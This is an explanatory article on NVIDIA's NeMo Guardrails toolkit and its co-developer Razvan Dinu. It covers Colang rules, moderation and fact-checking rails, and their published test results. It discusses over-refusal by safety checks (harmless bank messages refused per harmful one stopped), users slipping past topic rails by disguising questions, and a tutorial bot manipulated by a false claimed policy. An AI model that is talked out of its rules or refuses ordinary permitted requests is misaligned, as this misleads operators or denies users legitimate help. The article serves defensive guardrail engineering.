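# Razvan Dinu and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails

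## Who Razvan Dinu is, and the case for rules outside the model

NeMo Guardrails is an open-source toolkit from the chipmaker NVIDIA for adding rules to applications built on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and generates replies to prompts. A developer writes the rules, called guardrails or rails, and a program between the user and the model applies them while the application runs. For example, a shop can use them to have its chatbot answer questions about products and decline to discuss politics.

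### Dinu's public record

Razvan Dinu is one of the NVIDIA engineers who built NeMo Guardrails. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes the toolkit for a research audience, and a footnote gives Traian Rebedea and Dinu equal credit. The other three authors are Makesh Sreedhar, Christopher Parisien and Jonathan Cohen, and all five gave NVIDIA as their affiliation. The paper came out in December 2023 in the system demonstrations volume of EMNLP, a major conference on language processing. It is the only paper on Dinu's author page in the ACL Anthology, an archive of the field's publications.

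The rest of his visible work on the toolkit is on GitHub, where NVIDIA publishes the code. Under the account name "drazvan", he announced version 0.9.0, which completely overhauled Colang, the language developers use to write rails. In *Release v0.9.0*, he presented Colang 2.0 as a firmer basis for complex sets of rails, for software agents and for interactive avatars.

No public source calls Dinu the lead developer, and the release notes suggest that the work was shared. NVIDIA's *Releases* credits drazvan with several parts of version 0.10.0, including new evaluation tools, early support for exceptions and the Colang 2.0 edition of the library of ready-made rails. But a developer with the account name schuellc contributed the first preview of Colang 2.0, and another, Pouyanpi, contributed much of version 0.10.0. By March 2025, 75 people had contributed code, according to Ecosyste.ms, an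 index of open-source software. GitPedia's *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails*, a copy of the changelog, lists only the accounts tgasser-nv and Pouyanpi as publishers of the versions from November 2025 to May 2026. This could mean that Dinu left the project, or only that someone else now publishes the releases. His current position is unclear.

In 2017, the drazvan profile on GitHub listed a doctoral project on multi-agent systems (software in which many programs act and interact) and an engine called MASQit. A Razvan Dinu defended a doctorate in computer science at the University of Montpellier 2 in December 2012. His thesis, *Agents Web* (Dinu, 2012), formally defined MASQ, a model of multi-agent systems, and used it to design agents for the web. He had already presented work on MASQ with his two supervisors at a conference on autonomous agents, in *A formal approach to MASQ* (Dinu, Stratulat and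 Ferber, 2010). The 2017 profile gave no full name, so connecting it to this thesis is an inference, but a fairly safe one, since few people can have had both a doctoral project on MASQ and a login made up of D and Razvan.

The thesis somewhat resembles the later toolkit. Dinu wanted people to talk to agents on the web instead of opening another site, and he tested the design by building a platform called Kleenk. That name links the thesis to *Razvan Dinu*, an undated biography in the directory RomanianStartups.com. Its subject holds the Montpellier doctorate, founded Kleenk and then a company called 3Desk, and co-founded Logik Software, which serves the Romanian hospitality trade. The biography does not mention NVIDIA.

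No usable recording of a talk by Dinu about the toolkit has turned up. The available interview, Fiddler AI's *Inference, Guardrails, and Observability for LLMs with Jonathan Cohen*, is with his co-author, NVIDIA's vice president of applied research, so the case for the toolkit is best read as the joint view of the paper's five authors.

### How developers constrained models before

When the toolkit appeared, developers relied mostly on alignment training to control how a language model behaved. Typically, people collect a large set of prompts and responses and rate the responses by some criterion, such as harmlessness. Training then adjusts the model to favour the kind of response that people rated well. The best known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Rebedea and colleagues call the result an embedded rail, because the constraint is part of the model and stays in place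 wherever the model is used. A developer can also embed rails for a single application through prompt tuning, a light form of training that adapts a model to one task with much less computation than retraining the whole model.

Prompting requires no training. The developer adds text before or after the user's message describing how the model should behave, perhaps with a few sample exchanges. A refinement called chain-of-thought adds the reasoning that leads to each sample answer. Prompting is inexpensive, and the instructions can be changed quickly. But the model processes the instructions as more text, so a user may be able to override them with a sufficiently clever message.

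Chatbots built before language models could hold a conversation gave developers much tighter control. They had two components. The language-understanding component sorted each message into one of a fixed set of intents, such as "book a ticket", and picked out details like the date and destination. The dialogue manager looked up the current state of the conversation and selected the next one. Designers wrote all the intents, states and replies in advance. Rasa, an open-source package, and Google's DialogFlow are examples of this design. Such a bot could hardly say anything its designers had not approved, but it was rigid and took a lot of work to build and update.

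NeMo Guardrails combines the dialogue manager with the language model. The developer still writes out the important paths as flows, which are sequences of messages, events and actions that the application should follow. Where no flow applies, the language model generates one. Rebedea and colleagues give the example of a travel bot whose developer has written a flow for booking bus tickets. If a user asks for a flight instead, the model should generate a similar flow by itself, which the older kind of bot could not do.

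### The launch and the types of rail

NVIDIA released the toolkit in April 2023, and Tech Newsday's *Nvidia introduces NeMo Guardrails to safeguard AI applications* (2023) reported the release on April 27. Cohen announced it for the company in *Right on Track*, which was aimed at businesses. He promised that virtually any software developer could add a rule with a few lines of code, without a background in machine learning, and that the toolkit would work with all LLMs, including OpenAI's ChatGPT. He also called good guardrails a hard problem that would need a lot more research.

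The announcement sorted guardrails by the problems they prevent. Topical guardrails keep an application on its subject, so that a customer service assistant does not answer questions about the weather. Safety guardrails guard against false or offensive replies, and security guardrails limit which outside programs an application can connect to. In a technical post for the launch, NVIDIA classed attempts to trick the model into inappropriate answers as a safety problem and the execution of malicious code as a security problem.

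The paper has a different scheme, which follows the way a developer builds the rail. A topical rail steers the conversation by means of flows. An execution rail is any check that a developer writes in the programming language Python and calls from a flow, and the authors' own examples check facts, look for invented claims and screen messages for harm. The later documentation changed the scheme again and sorts rails by the point at which they act. In the introductory file that Ecosyste.ms copied in March 2025 there are five types, and NVIDIA still listed five in the spring of 2026. The schemes correspond only roughly:

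| What the rail does | Launch, 2023 | Paper, 2023 | Later documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers the conversation | Topical | Topical | Dialog |
| Checks or alters the user's message before the model sees it | Safety | Execution (input moderation) | Input |
| Checks or alters the reply before the user sees it | Safety | Execution (output moderation, fact-checking, hallucination) | Output |
| Filters passages from a document store before they enter the prompt | No separate type | No separate type | Retrieval |
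| Checks what goes into and comes out of external tools | Security | Execution (custom actions) | Execution |

The term "execution rail" is likely to mislead because its meaning changed. In the paper, it includes checks for harmful requests. In the later documentation, those checks are input rails, and "execution rail" refers only to checks on tools.

### The argument for programmable rails

Rebedea and colleagues call their own kind of rail programmable: a developer writes it, and it runs outside the model. Their reasons for wanting such rails come at several places in the paper. Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

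1. An application needs rules of its own, which the maker of the model had no reason to train in.
2. Training a rule into a model takes many labelled examples, and the developer of the application cannot easily change the result afterwards.
3. A rule outside the model needs no training, works with different models, and is open to anyone who can read the file.
4. So developers should write their own rules outside the model, as a supplement to the general ones inside it.

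The first step is hard to dispute, because a bank may want its assistant to avoid giving investment advice while a brokerage wants its assistant to give it. One set of rails embedded in the model cannot suit both.

The claim about training costs is true of the standard method, but Dinu and his co-authors note an exception. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model rates the responses, so human labels aren't needed. That makes a new embedded rail cheaper, but someone must still run the training, and a company that rents a model from another firm may be unable to. Changing a programmable rail only requires editing a text file. Prompting has the same advantage, and the paper counts it as a way of adding programmable rails. The toolkit adds a dialogue manager, which uses ordinary code rather than the model to choose the next step when a message matches a flow.

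NeMo Guardrails can work with different models, but it may need adjusting for them. Dinu and his co-authors ran it with OpenAI's models and with smaller open ones such as Falcon and Llama 2, but they wrote separate prompts for different models. They also found that gpt-3.5-turbo described the same kind of message in more varied words than other models did, so a looser method of matching suited it better. According to GitPedia, version 0.20.0, released in January 2026, had to filter out the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's output is, for OpenAI's reasoning models. A company that switches models can keep its flows, but it should expect to test them again.

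Colang is a mixture of English and Python, and a manager with no training in machine learning or programming could probably follow a simple flow, such as a rule that the bot declines whenever a user asks about politics. But the file shows only part of how that rule will be applied. A reader can't tell from it whether a question about the mayor's parking policy will count as politics, because the language model classifies the message when it arrives.

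The authors advise developers to avoid using the toolkit as a stand-alone solution whenever possible, "especially for safety-specific rails", and to combine its programmable rails with those embedded in a well-aligned model. They consider the toolkit viable on its own for bots that carry out a defined task, such as booking travel, because customised models for every possible task are hard to develop. They also warn that developers should strengthen the sample applications, which show how to build a rail, before relying on them for safety.

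### How far the rails are independent of the model

The design in the paper puts rules outside the model, but they would hold only partly if the model failed, because the system still relies on the LLM at several steps. The runtime, the program that interprets Colang, first finds the developer's sample messages that most resemble the user's message and puts them into a prompt. The LLM then writes a canonical form, a short phrase in plain English for the message's meaning, such as "ask about politics". If a flow covers that phrase, the runtime takes the next step from the flow. Otherwise, the LLM generates the next step too. In either case, the LLM usually words the reply.

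So the fixed rule takes effect only after the model has classified the message, and it is only as reliable as that classification. If a user puts a political question inside a request for a short story, the model may label it as a request for fiction. The flow about politics then never starts, even though the rule works as the developer wrote it.

The safety checks in the paper depend on the model even more. To screen a user's message, the runtime asks an LLM to answer yes or no to whether the instruction would make a language model break its moderation policies. The checks on replies, facts and invented claims work similarly. Rebedea and colleagues specify a "powerful, well-aligned LLM" for screening messages and replies. A well-aligned LLM is one with good embedded rails, so the moderation rail depends on the same kind of training it is meant to back up. This makes the advice to use both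 kinds of rail together close to a technical requirement.

The second check can still help, because a model that has been manipulated into giving a harmful answer may still classify that answer as harmful when given it alone. The prompt for checking replies leaves out the user's message, so the attacker's wording does not reach the checking model directly. The paper's tests offer some support for this, since gpt-3.5-turbo blocked more harmful prompts with moderation rails than without them. The check on incoming messages has less protection because its prompt contains the attack itself.

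The value of the outer layer therefore depends on how well alignment training carries over to situations it did not cover. If it carries over well, the LLM judge is trustworthy, but the main model will also refuse most harmful requests unaided, leaving the judge little to catch. If it carries over badly, a second check is more necessary but an LLM judge is less reliable. Topical rails are less exposed to this problem, because keeping a bank's assistant off the subject of football depends more on a model's ability to recognise football than on its alignment.

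One way to make the checks less dependent on the main model is to give them to a different model. Dinu and his co-authors said in 2023 that they hoped to supplement their prompts with customised models for some of the checks. NVIDIA now offers guardrail services that run as separate programs, coordinated by the toolkit, and lists content moderation, jailbreak detection (spotting attempts to talk a model out of its rules) and topic control among their uses. According to GitPedia, version 0.21.0 added an engine in March 2026 that runs such checks in parallel. With a separate checking model, an attack that works on the main model no longer automatically works on the check. But the checking model is also trained, and what it classes as harmful depends largely on that training. The developer decides when to call it and what the application does with the result.

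## Writing dialogue rules in Colang

To keep its assistant out of politics, a bank has to supply some sample political questions, a refusal, and a flow that connects them. This file does the job in Colang 1.0, the version that the toolkit uses by default:

```
define user ask about politics
  "Which party should I support?"
  "Is the president doing a good job?"
  "What do you make of the new immigration law?"
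```

define user ask about mortgage rates
  "What is your rate on a five-year mortgage?"
  "Will mortgage rates come down soon?"
  "Can I fix my rate for longer?"

define bot refuse to discuss politics
  "I can't discuss politics, but I can help with your accounts."

define flow politics
  user ask about politics
  bot refuse to discuss politics
```

The phrase after `define user` is the canonical form, and the lines under it are sample messages. The samples show the model what the phrase covers, so a customer does not have to use the same words. The `define bot` block pairs a canonical form for the assistant's reply with the exact text of that reply. Mortgage rates have no flow because the bank lets the model answer those questions. The mortgage samples still give the model an alternative when a question mentions both the government and a mortgage.

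NVIDIA's *Colang 1.0 Language Syntax* also describes longer flows, which can branch on a stored value with `if` or on the user's next message with `when`. The bank could use `when` to offer a human adviser to a customer who objects to the refusal. Flows can also call Python code, so NVIDIA warns developers to inspect Colang files from untrusted sources before loading them.

### How the runtime handles a message

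When a customer asks, "Has the mayor done anything useful?", the runtime turns the message into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for the sample messages with the closest vectors. According to *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, produces the vectors and the Annoy algorithm searches them. The runtime then puts the five closest samples into a prompt, as NVIDIA's *Core Colang Concepts* explains. The bank's file has only six samples, so all but one go in whatever the customer asks. In a file with hundreds, the search determines which canonical forms the prompt includes.

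The prompt also contains general instructions, a sample conversation and the current conversation. Each earlier user message has its canonical form written underneath, and the LLM has to supply the form for the newest message. If the LLM also predicts the reply, the runtime keeps only the first line.

Here the LLM should write "ask about politics". The runtime then finds the matching flow, `politics`, and takes the refusal as the next step. A question about mortgage rates would match no flow, so the runtime would prompt the LLM again to propose a next step, such as "respond about mortgage rates". According to Dong and colleagues, this second prompt includes the most similar flows as examples.

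The last stage produces the reply. The file contains a text for the refusal, so the runtime sends it unchanged. If the file had several, the runtime would pick one at random, and if it had none, the LLM would write the reply. The political question therefore takes one call to the model, while the mortgage question takes three. Rebedea and colleagues set the temperature to zero for the canonical form and the next step, which keeps those choices as consistent as possible, and raised it for the reply so that the wording would vary.

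NVIDIA's *Topical Rails* demonstrates what a flow adds to ordinary instructions. A bot for questions about company policy, given only general instructions to stay on topic, refused to explain how to cook an apple pie. But it began to cooperate when the user claimed that the policy included two apple pie recipes and asked for the first. NVIDIA then added a canonical form for cooking, with two sample questions about pasta, and a flow that made the bot refuse such questions. The LLM now labelled the same message "ask about cooking", and the bot declined.

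So the classification can catch a disguised message, although this is a single example that NVIDIA picked for a tutorial. The LLM worded the refusal in the tutorial itself, and it repeated the user's claim that the company lets staff cook in the kitchen. A bank would do better to write its refusals out in full, because an LLM that words its own can still comment on the subject it is declining to discuss.

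### Canonical forms and intents

A canonical form serves much the same purpose as an intent in an older chatbot, and NVIDIA tells developers they can think of the two as the same thing. However, the LLM writes the canonical form, using the developer's phrases as a guide, and can write a new phrase instead of picking from a closed list.

This helps with messages that nobody planned for. If a customer asks how to close a late parent's account and the file doesn't cover this, the LLM can write "ask about closing account of deceased relative" and continue the conversation using that description. An older bot would have to match the message to the nearest intent or ask the customer to rephrase.

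But the same freedom can keep a rule from being applied. The LLM might label the question about the mayor "ask for opinion on local official", which is reasonable but isn't the phrase in the flow, so a runtime that requires an exact match will not start the flow. To fix this, the runtime can accept a phrase that is close enough in meaning to one in the file. The developer then has to set a similarity threshold loose enough to catch paraphrases but strict enough to let a customer ask how to cancel a direct debit to a political party.

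NVIDIA's current prompt is slightly closer to the older design. Unlike the 2023 prompt, it instructs the LLM to choose an intent from a list, but the LLM can still give one that isn't listed. In NVIDIA's example, the only listed intent was "express greeting", yet the LLM labelled a question about the capital of France "ask general question", a phrase from the sample conversation.

### The 2023 test on banking messages

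Rebedea and colleagues tested this mechanism on a public collection of banking messages, built for training chatbots of the older kind. They turned its 77 intents into canonical forms, wrote a simple flow for each, and ran 231 messages through the system, three per intent. They also varied the number of sample messages per intent that the runtime could search. The scores are the share of messages that the system got right:

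| Model | Samples per intent | Canonical form, exact match | Canonical form, similar wording accepted | Next step, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | All | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| text-davinci-003 | 3 | 0.65 | – | 0.73 |
| text-davinci-003 | 1 | 0.50 | – | 0.63 |
| llama2-13b-chat | All | 0.76 | – | 0.78 |
| falcon-7b-instruct | All | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | All | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
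| dolly-v2-3b | All | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.40 |

These models are several generations old, so their scores don't indicate what a bank would get today. The effect of using fewer samples is more useful. With one sample per intent instead of all of them, text-davinci-003 lost more than a third of its correct answers. The paper recommends at least three samples for each canonical form, though the score with three was still 12 points below the score with the full set. NVIDIA's tutorial on topical rails gives most forbidden topics a single sample for simplicity, and warns that performance depends strongly on the number and quality of the examples.

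The score of 0.38 for gpt-3.5-turbo greatly understates how well the model recognised the topic. The score rose to 0.73 when the test accepted similar wording, which means that for about 80 of the 231 messages the model produced the right meaning in the wrong words. A developer who looked only at the failed refusals might conclude that the model could not recognise the topic. The toolkit's `explain` function would reveal the wording problem, because it displays the canonical form that the LLM produced for each message.

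In every row, the next step was correct more often than the canonical form. This is probably because the LLM can still choose the right next step after generating the wrong canonical form. If no flow matches "ask for opinion on local official", the LLM chooses the next step using a prompt that contains similar flows. The politics flow is likely to be among them, and the LLM may well copy its refusal. This gives the bank some protection, but the refusal then depends on the model following an example, because the runtime is no longer enforcing a rule.

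With 231 messages, a difference of one point is about two messages, so the test cannot show whether text-davinci-003 or llama2-13b-chat is better. The bank also needs to know how often the system would catch a political question and how often it would mistake a banking question for a political one. The test could not measure either, because every message belonged to one of the 77 banking intents. The people who wrote the messages were not trying to get around a rule, and the test used single messages rather than long conversations in which a customer drifts from interest rates to the central bank and then to the government.

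NVIDIA has since built a test that covers some of this. It accompanies the company's Llama 3.1 NemoGuard 8B TopicControl, a model that labels the user's latest message "on-topic" or "off-topic" according to a written instruction about allowed topics. The model's training data consisted of 1,080 artificial conversations, each with about four off-topic turns inserted. For the test, NVIDIA took 20 conversations about banking, a subject absent from the training data, and had two experts write five distracting messages for each.

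Those 100 messages make up 11% of the turns, so a model that labeled everything on-topic would be right 89% of the time. A useful score would have to count missed distractions and false alarms separately. NVIDIA's description of the model includes no scores, so a bank would have to run its own test. The model is easy enough to try. In NVIDIA's *Restrict Topics with Llama 3.1 NemoGuard 8B TopicControl NIM*, the developer adds it to the configuration file as a check on incoming messages, without having to write any flows.

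### How much depends on the search for examples

Dong and colleagues, most of them at the University of Liverpool, reviewed NeMo Guardrails alongside two other open-source tools, Llama Guard and Guardrails AI. They describe its effectiveness as "closely tied to the performance of the KNN method", the k-nearest neighbours search that picks the closest sample messages. If the search returns five samples about mortgages for a question about the mayor, the phrase "ask about politics" may never reach the prompt, and the LLM would have to generate it by chance.

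The banking figures only partly support this. The fall from 0.77 to 0.50 shows that the system performs worse when the search has fewer good samples to find. But when all the samples were available and every model used the same index, exact-match scores still ranged from 0.32 to 0.77, a gap the search cannot explain. Accepting similar wording narrowed the range to between 0.62 and 0.82, so much of the gap came from models that did not reproduce the given phrases exactly. In 2023, then, the choice of model mattered at least as much as the search. The paper did not try a different search method or embedding model, which would have tested the criticism directly.

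Newer models probably copy the supplied phrases more reliably. If so, poor retrieval would account for a larger share of the remaining errors, and the criticism would matter more now than when Dong and colleagues made it. A bank can reduce the risk with little effort by adding samples that resemble its customers' real questions, including indirect ones.

Dong and colleagues also complain more broadly that all three tools supply basic infrastructure without thorough studies of whether developers can build a satisfactory guardrail with it. For example, they want to know how such systems handle situations the developer did not foresee. The banking test provides little evidence on this, since its messages all came from intents the developers had already written down.

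### Why NVIDIA redesigned Colang

Colang 1.0 suits a text chat in which the user and the bot take turns. NVIDIA also wanted to use the language for voice assistants, game characters, animated avatars and software agents, and its *Colang Guide* lists the obstacles. Version 1.0 had special constructs for text messages but not for gestures or images. It could not run several actions or start several flows at once, and it slowed down as the number of events in a conversation grew.

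Both versions of Colang treat a conversation as a stream of events, such as a user speaking, an action finishing or a rail being triggered. In Colang 2.0, many flows can monitor the stream at the same time, each waiting for its own pattern. An avatar in a bank branch could nod while it listened, with one flow controlling its posture and another the conversation. An agent could start looking up a customer's records and keep talking until the result arrived, whereas in Colang 1.0 the flow would have to stop and wait.

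The other main change is how a program starts. Colang 1.0 activates every flow as soon as it is loaded, and starts using the LLM as soon as the file defines a user message. Colang 2.0 starts with a flow named `main`, and other flows run only if `main` or another flow activates or calls them. NVIDIA's *What's Changed* also describes smaller borrowings from Python, including imports and variables that are local to a flow unless the developer makes them global.

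In 2025, NeMo Guardrails 0.15.0 brought one of the benefits to the older language, Colang 1.0, by letting it run several rails in parallel to reduce delay. A bank that only wants faster checks therefore has less reason to switch, but the release did not add gestures or parallel conversations to Colang 1.0.

### Moving the bank's rule to Colang 2.0

The developer first sets `colang_version: "2.x"` in the configuration file, as in NVIDIA's *Getting Started*. The rule itself, without the mortgage samples, becomes:

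```
import core
import llm

flow main
  activate llm continuation
  activate politics

flow politics
  user asked about politics
  bot refuse to discuss politics

flow user asked about politics
  user said "Which party should I support?"
    or user said "Is the president doing a good job?"
    or user said "What do you make of the new immigration law?"

flow bot refuse to discuss politics
  bot say "I can't discuss politics, but I can help with your accounts."
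```

Sample messages and replies are now flows too. By convention, flows for what the user does are named in the past tense, and flows for what the bot should do are named in the imperative. Because `user said` is only one kind of event, the developer could include a gesture alongside it.

The two `activate` lines are easy to overlook. NVIDIA's *Dialog Rails* shows that without `llm continuation` a bot responds only to the exact sample messages, so the question about the mayor would not trigger the refusal. If the developer forgets `activate politics`, the rule never runs. In Colang 1.0 the rule would have been active from the start, so a bank that moves to 2.0 should test the new file with a few political questions before relying on it.

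The `nemoguardrails convert` command automates much of the rewriting from Colang 1.0 to 2.0. It changes `define user` to `flow user`, puts `user said` before the samples, marks the flows that need activating and adds a `main` flow. It works by finding and replacing patterns of text, and NVIDIA's *Migrating from Colang 1 to Colang 2* tells developers always to review the result by hand. The command does not change user flows to the past tense. It also does not fix names that contain words like "and", which Colang 2.0 does not allow in a flow's definition, so a bank with a canonical form such as "ask about savings and loans" would have to rename it. The command checks the new files for syntax errors only if the developer adds an option, and it changes files in place, so the developer should keep the old version under version control.

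Whether the move is worth making depends partly on how finished Colang 2.0 is. An early release note from NVIDIA said that Colang 2.0 would replace version 1.0, which NVIDIA would eventually remove. In the announcement of version 0.9.0 of the toolkit, Dinu, posting as drazvan, expected Colang 2.0 to leave beta and become the default in version 0.11.0, but that did not happen. The *Colang 2.0 Guide* still called it a beta in June 2026, and the *Colang Guide* still had 1.0 as the default in August. By November the toolkit had reached version 0.24.1, and the *Release Notes* for that version mention no change in Colang 2.0's status.

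NVIDIA's documentation doesn't explain the delay, but unfinished work may be part of the reason. Dinu said in the announcement that developers could not yet use the library of ready-made rails with Colang 2.0 or get a log of which rails had run, and promised to fix both by version 0.11.0. Version 0.10.0 added support for the library, but in August 2026 the *Colang Guide* still described it as "not yet fully usable" and the log as missing. A bank might well need that log to see why its assistant refused a customer. Colang 1.0 is the safer choice for now for a text assistant with a few forbidden topics, but a developer who needs avatars or several conversations at once will have to use the Colang 2.0 beta.

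## Adding checks for harmful requests and false answers

The developer adds a check on the customer's message, the assistant's reply, or both to handle problems that a flow about politics doesn't cover. For example, a customer might ask for help forging a letter from the bank, or the assistant might quote the wrong mortgage rate.

### Writing a check

Rebedea and colleagues describe three steps. The developer writes an action, which is a Python function that examines the conversation and returns a result, then calls the action from a flow, and finally has the flow respond to the result. Suppose the bank never wants its assistant to display a full card number. This action looks for 16 digits in a row:

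```python
from nemoguardrails.actions import action
import re

@action(is_system_action=True)
async def reply_has_no_card_number(context=None):
    reply = context.get("bot_message", "")
    return re.search(r"\b\d{16}\b", reply) is None
```

The flow calls it with `execute`:

```
define bot refuse to show card number
  "I can't show card numbers in this chat."

define flow check card numbers
  $allowed = execute reply_has_no_card_number
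  if not $allowed
    bot refuse to show card number
    stop
```

The developer then lists `check card numbers` under the output rails in the configuration file, and the runtime applies it to every reply. This check doesn't use a language model, so it always gives the same result for the same text. But it would miss a card number with a space after every fourth digit.

The action returns `True` when the reply is acceptable, a convention worth keeping. According to NVIDIA's *Creating Custom Actions*, the toolkit by default treats `True` as permission and `False`, or any number below 0.5, as a reason to block. But the sample card-number filter on the same page returns `True` when it finds a card number. A developer who copied that filter and relied on the default would allow only replies that contain card numbers.

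Here the bank refuses outright. The 2023 paper's sample flow for fact-checking replaces an unsupported answer with a message that the bot doesn't know. Its sample flow for invented claims about people keeps the answer and adds a warning, which suits replies that are doubtful but not dangerous. Since version 0.24.0, according to NVIDIA, an action can also return an explicit decision to allow, block or transform a text. So a check could mask the card number and keep the rest of the reply.

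### Asking a model to judge harm

No pattern of characters can identify a request for help with fraud, so the toolkit's moderation checks use an LLM to judge the customer's message and then the reply. The customer gets the reply only if both pass.

Rebedea and colleagues tested the checks on 200 prompts from public datasets by the AI company Anthropic. They drew 100 at random from the prompts that human raters had scored as most successful at provoking bad answers. The other 100 were genuine requests for help.

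| Model | Checks | Harmful prompts blocked | Helpful prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | None | 24% | 0% |
| text-davinci-003 | Input | 87% | 3% |
| text-davinci-003 | Input and output | 97% | 5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | None | 93% | 0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Input and output | About 99% | 2% |

The checks did most of the work for text-davinci-003, which refused little unaided. They had far less to add to gpt-3.5-turbo.

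NVIDIA's *Evaluate NeMo Guardrails Library Performance* reports lower figures from a June 2023 test with prompts from the same two sources. Moderation blocked 80% of harmful prompts with text-davinci-003 and 70% with gpt-3.5-turbo. In the paper, gpt-3.5-turbo refused 93% even without any checks, so the two tests probably measured different things. The June figures may count only what the checks flagged, not the model's own refusals. The samples also differed, because the June test did not select the most successful attacks.

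### How many harmless messages the checks refuse

Half of the prompts in the paper's test were harmful, but most of a bank's customers just want to know about their accounts. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 messages and 1% of them are harmful. At the paper's rates, gpt-3.5-turbo alone would refuse 93 of the 100 harmful messages, and with both checks it would refuse 99. The checks would also refuse 2% of the 9,900 harmless messages, or 198, which is about 33 for each additional harmful message stopped.

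The ratio of harmless messages refused to additional harmful ones stopped depends heavily on who uses the assistant and on the model. If 10% of the messages were harmful, the checks would stop 60 more of them and refuse 180 harmless ones, a ratio of three to one. With text-davinci-003 and 1% harmful messages, the ratio would be about seven to one, because that model refused so little by itself.

The figure of 198 is also very uncertain, because it comes from only two refusals in 100 helpful prompts. That result is consistent with a true rate between about 0.2% and 7%, or roughly 25 to 700 harmless refusals. A bank could accept even 33 harmless refusals for each extra message stopped if those messages were attempts at fraud, since a customer with a harmless question can rephrase it or call a branch. That ratio would be too high if the messages were mostly insults.

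### Checking an answer against its source

Many assistants search a collection of documents for relevant passages and put them in the prompt. The fact-checking rail prompts an LLM to judge, using only those passages, whether they entail the assistant's reply, meaning that the reply must be true if the passages are true.

NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* explains that in the current version, a flow must set `$check_facts` to `True` before the reply that needs checking. The bank could do this in a flow for questions about mortgage rates and skip the check for small talk. But if the LLM misclassified a question about rates, the reply would not be checked.

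Rebedea and colleagues tested the rail on MS MARCO, a public collection of questions with answers and supporting passages. Half of the answers were correct. For the other half, text-davinci-003 rewrote correct answers so that they looked similar but the passage no longer supported them. Both OpenAI models judged about 80% of the answers correctly.

NVIDIA ran a similar test in November 2023, with 100 answers of each kind. It included AlignScore, a much smaller model trained specifically to score how well a text agrees with its source. NVIDIA added Google's gemini-1.0-pro in March 2024.

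| Checker | Supported answers accepted | Unsupported answers caught | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 70% | 93% | 81.5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 76% | 89% | 82.5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 92% | 69% | 80.5% |
| gemini-1.0-pro | 92% | 93% | 92.5% |
| AlignScore, base | 81% | 88% | 84.5% |
| AlignScore, large | 87% | 90% | 88.5% |

The first two columns matter more than the overall score. Suppose the assistant gives 1,000 answers and the bank's documents support 950 of them. Both gpt-3.5-turbo and the large AlignScore model would catch about 45 of the 50 unsupported answers, but gpt-3.5-turbo would also reject 228 supported answers, and AlignScore about 124.

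Small differences in the table mean little. In the paper, gpt-3.5-turbo was better than text-davinci-003 at catching unsupported answers but worse at accepting supported ones, the reverse of the result here. NVIDIA treated an answer as supported if its AlignScore was 0.7 or higher, because that threshold had worked best in its testing. If that testing used these same answers, the AlignScore results are probably a little too high.

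An answer can pass this check and still be false. If the search returns last month's rate sheet, a reply that quotes last month's rate will pass. The prompt also leaves out the customer's question, so someone who asks about a two-year mortgage could get the five-year rate, and the passages would still support the reply. The check can also reject a true answer, because it should reject statements that the passages don't contain.

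### Checking whether several answers agree

When there is no document to check an answer against, the toolkit can use a hallucination check adapted from a method called SelfCheckGPT. The check assumes that a model's answers to the same question will agree if the model has learned the answer and will differ in detail if they are made up. The toolkit has the LLM answer the question several times at a high temperature, then uses another LLM call to judge whether one answer agrees with the rest. According to NVIDIA, the current version generates two extra answers by default. The developer can block a suspect reply or add a warning.

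For the 2023 test, Rebedea and colleagues wrote 20 questions with a false premise, such as when people established an undersea city in the Gulf of Mexico. The model text-davinci-003 never detected that a question had no answer, and the check caught 70% of its replies. Without the check, gpt-3.5-turbo detected this or warned that it might be wrong for 65% of the questions.

In the paper's main text, the check raised this to 95%, a gain of 30 points, but the appendix gives the gain as 25%. NVIDIA also reports a rise from 65% to 90%, so the 95% is probably an error. The two figures differ by one question out of 20.

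This method works well on false-premise questions, because a model that invents a founding date is unlikely to invent the same one twice. The check is much weaker against errors the model has learned. If a government raised its limit on insured deposits after the model's training, all three answers might agree on the old limit, and the false answer would pass.

The test could not measure false alarms, because none of the questions had a right answer. A check that flagged every reply would have scored 100%. False alarms could be common in practice, especially for open questions. A model asked for three ways to save for a deposit might give a different sensible list each time, and the check could flag those differences as a sign of false answers.

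Developers can now use other models to check answers. Lynx, from Patronus AI, detects unsupported claims in answers based on documents. NVIDIA also supports rails that use Cleanlab's Trustworthy Language Model to score how trustworthy a reply is.

### Safety models in place of the moderation prompts

The toolkit still includes the moderation prompts, but NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check* describes its examples as only a starting point. For production, NVIDIA's *Configuration Structure*, a guide to the company's guardrail service, recommends a dedicated safety model. The prompts can fail with newer models that reason before answering, because by default the service allows only three tokens (words or pieces of words) for the check's yes-or-no answer. A reasoning model may run out of tokens before it gives a verdict, and the service then blocks the message. If a bank upgraded its main model to a reasoning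 model without raising the limit, its assistant could refuse harmless questions.

A dedicated safety model labels text as safe or unsafe and often names the type of harm. The developer adds it to the configuration file as an input or output rail. NVIDIA's *Content Safety* lists models from several companies, including Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard.

In January 2024, NVIDIA compared Llama Guard with the longer of its two moderation prompts, run on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. ToxicChat, one of the test sets, had 10,165 user messages, 7.2% of them harmful. The prompt caught 85% of the harmful messages and Llama Guard caught 44%. But the prompt also flagged about 3,300 harmless messages, roughly a third of the total, while Llama Guard flagged about 160. On 1,680 messages from OpenAI's moderation test set, the prompt caught 88% of the harmful messages and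 Llama Guard caught 66%, but Llama Guard again had far fewer false alarms.

The wording of the prompt probably explains many of its false alarms. It instructs the LLM to block any message that contains code or garbled language, or that asks the assistant to impersonate someone. In a tutorial, NVIDIA promises that Llama Guard will moderate significantly better than the prompts. On ToxicChat, Llama Guard did raise significantly fewer false alarms, but it missed more than half of the harmful messages.

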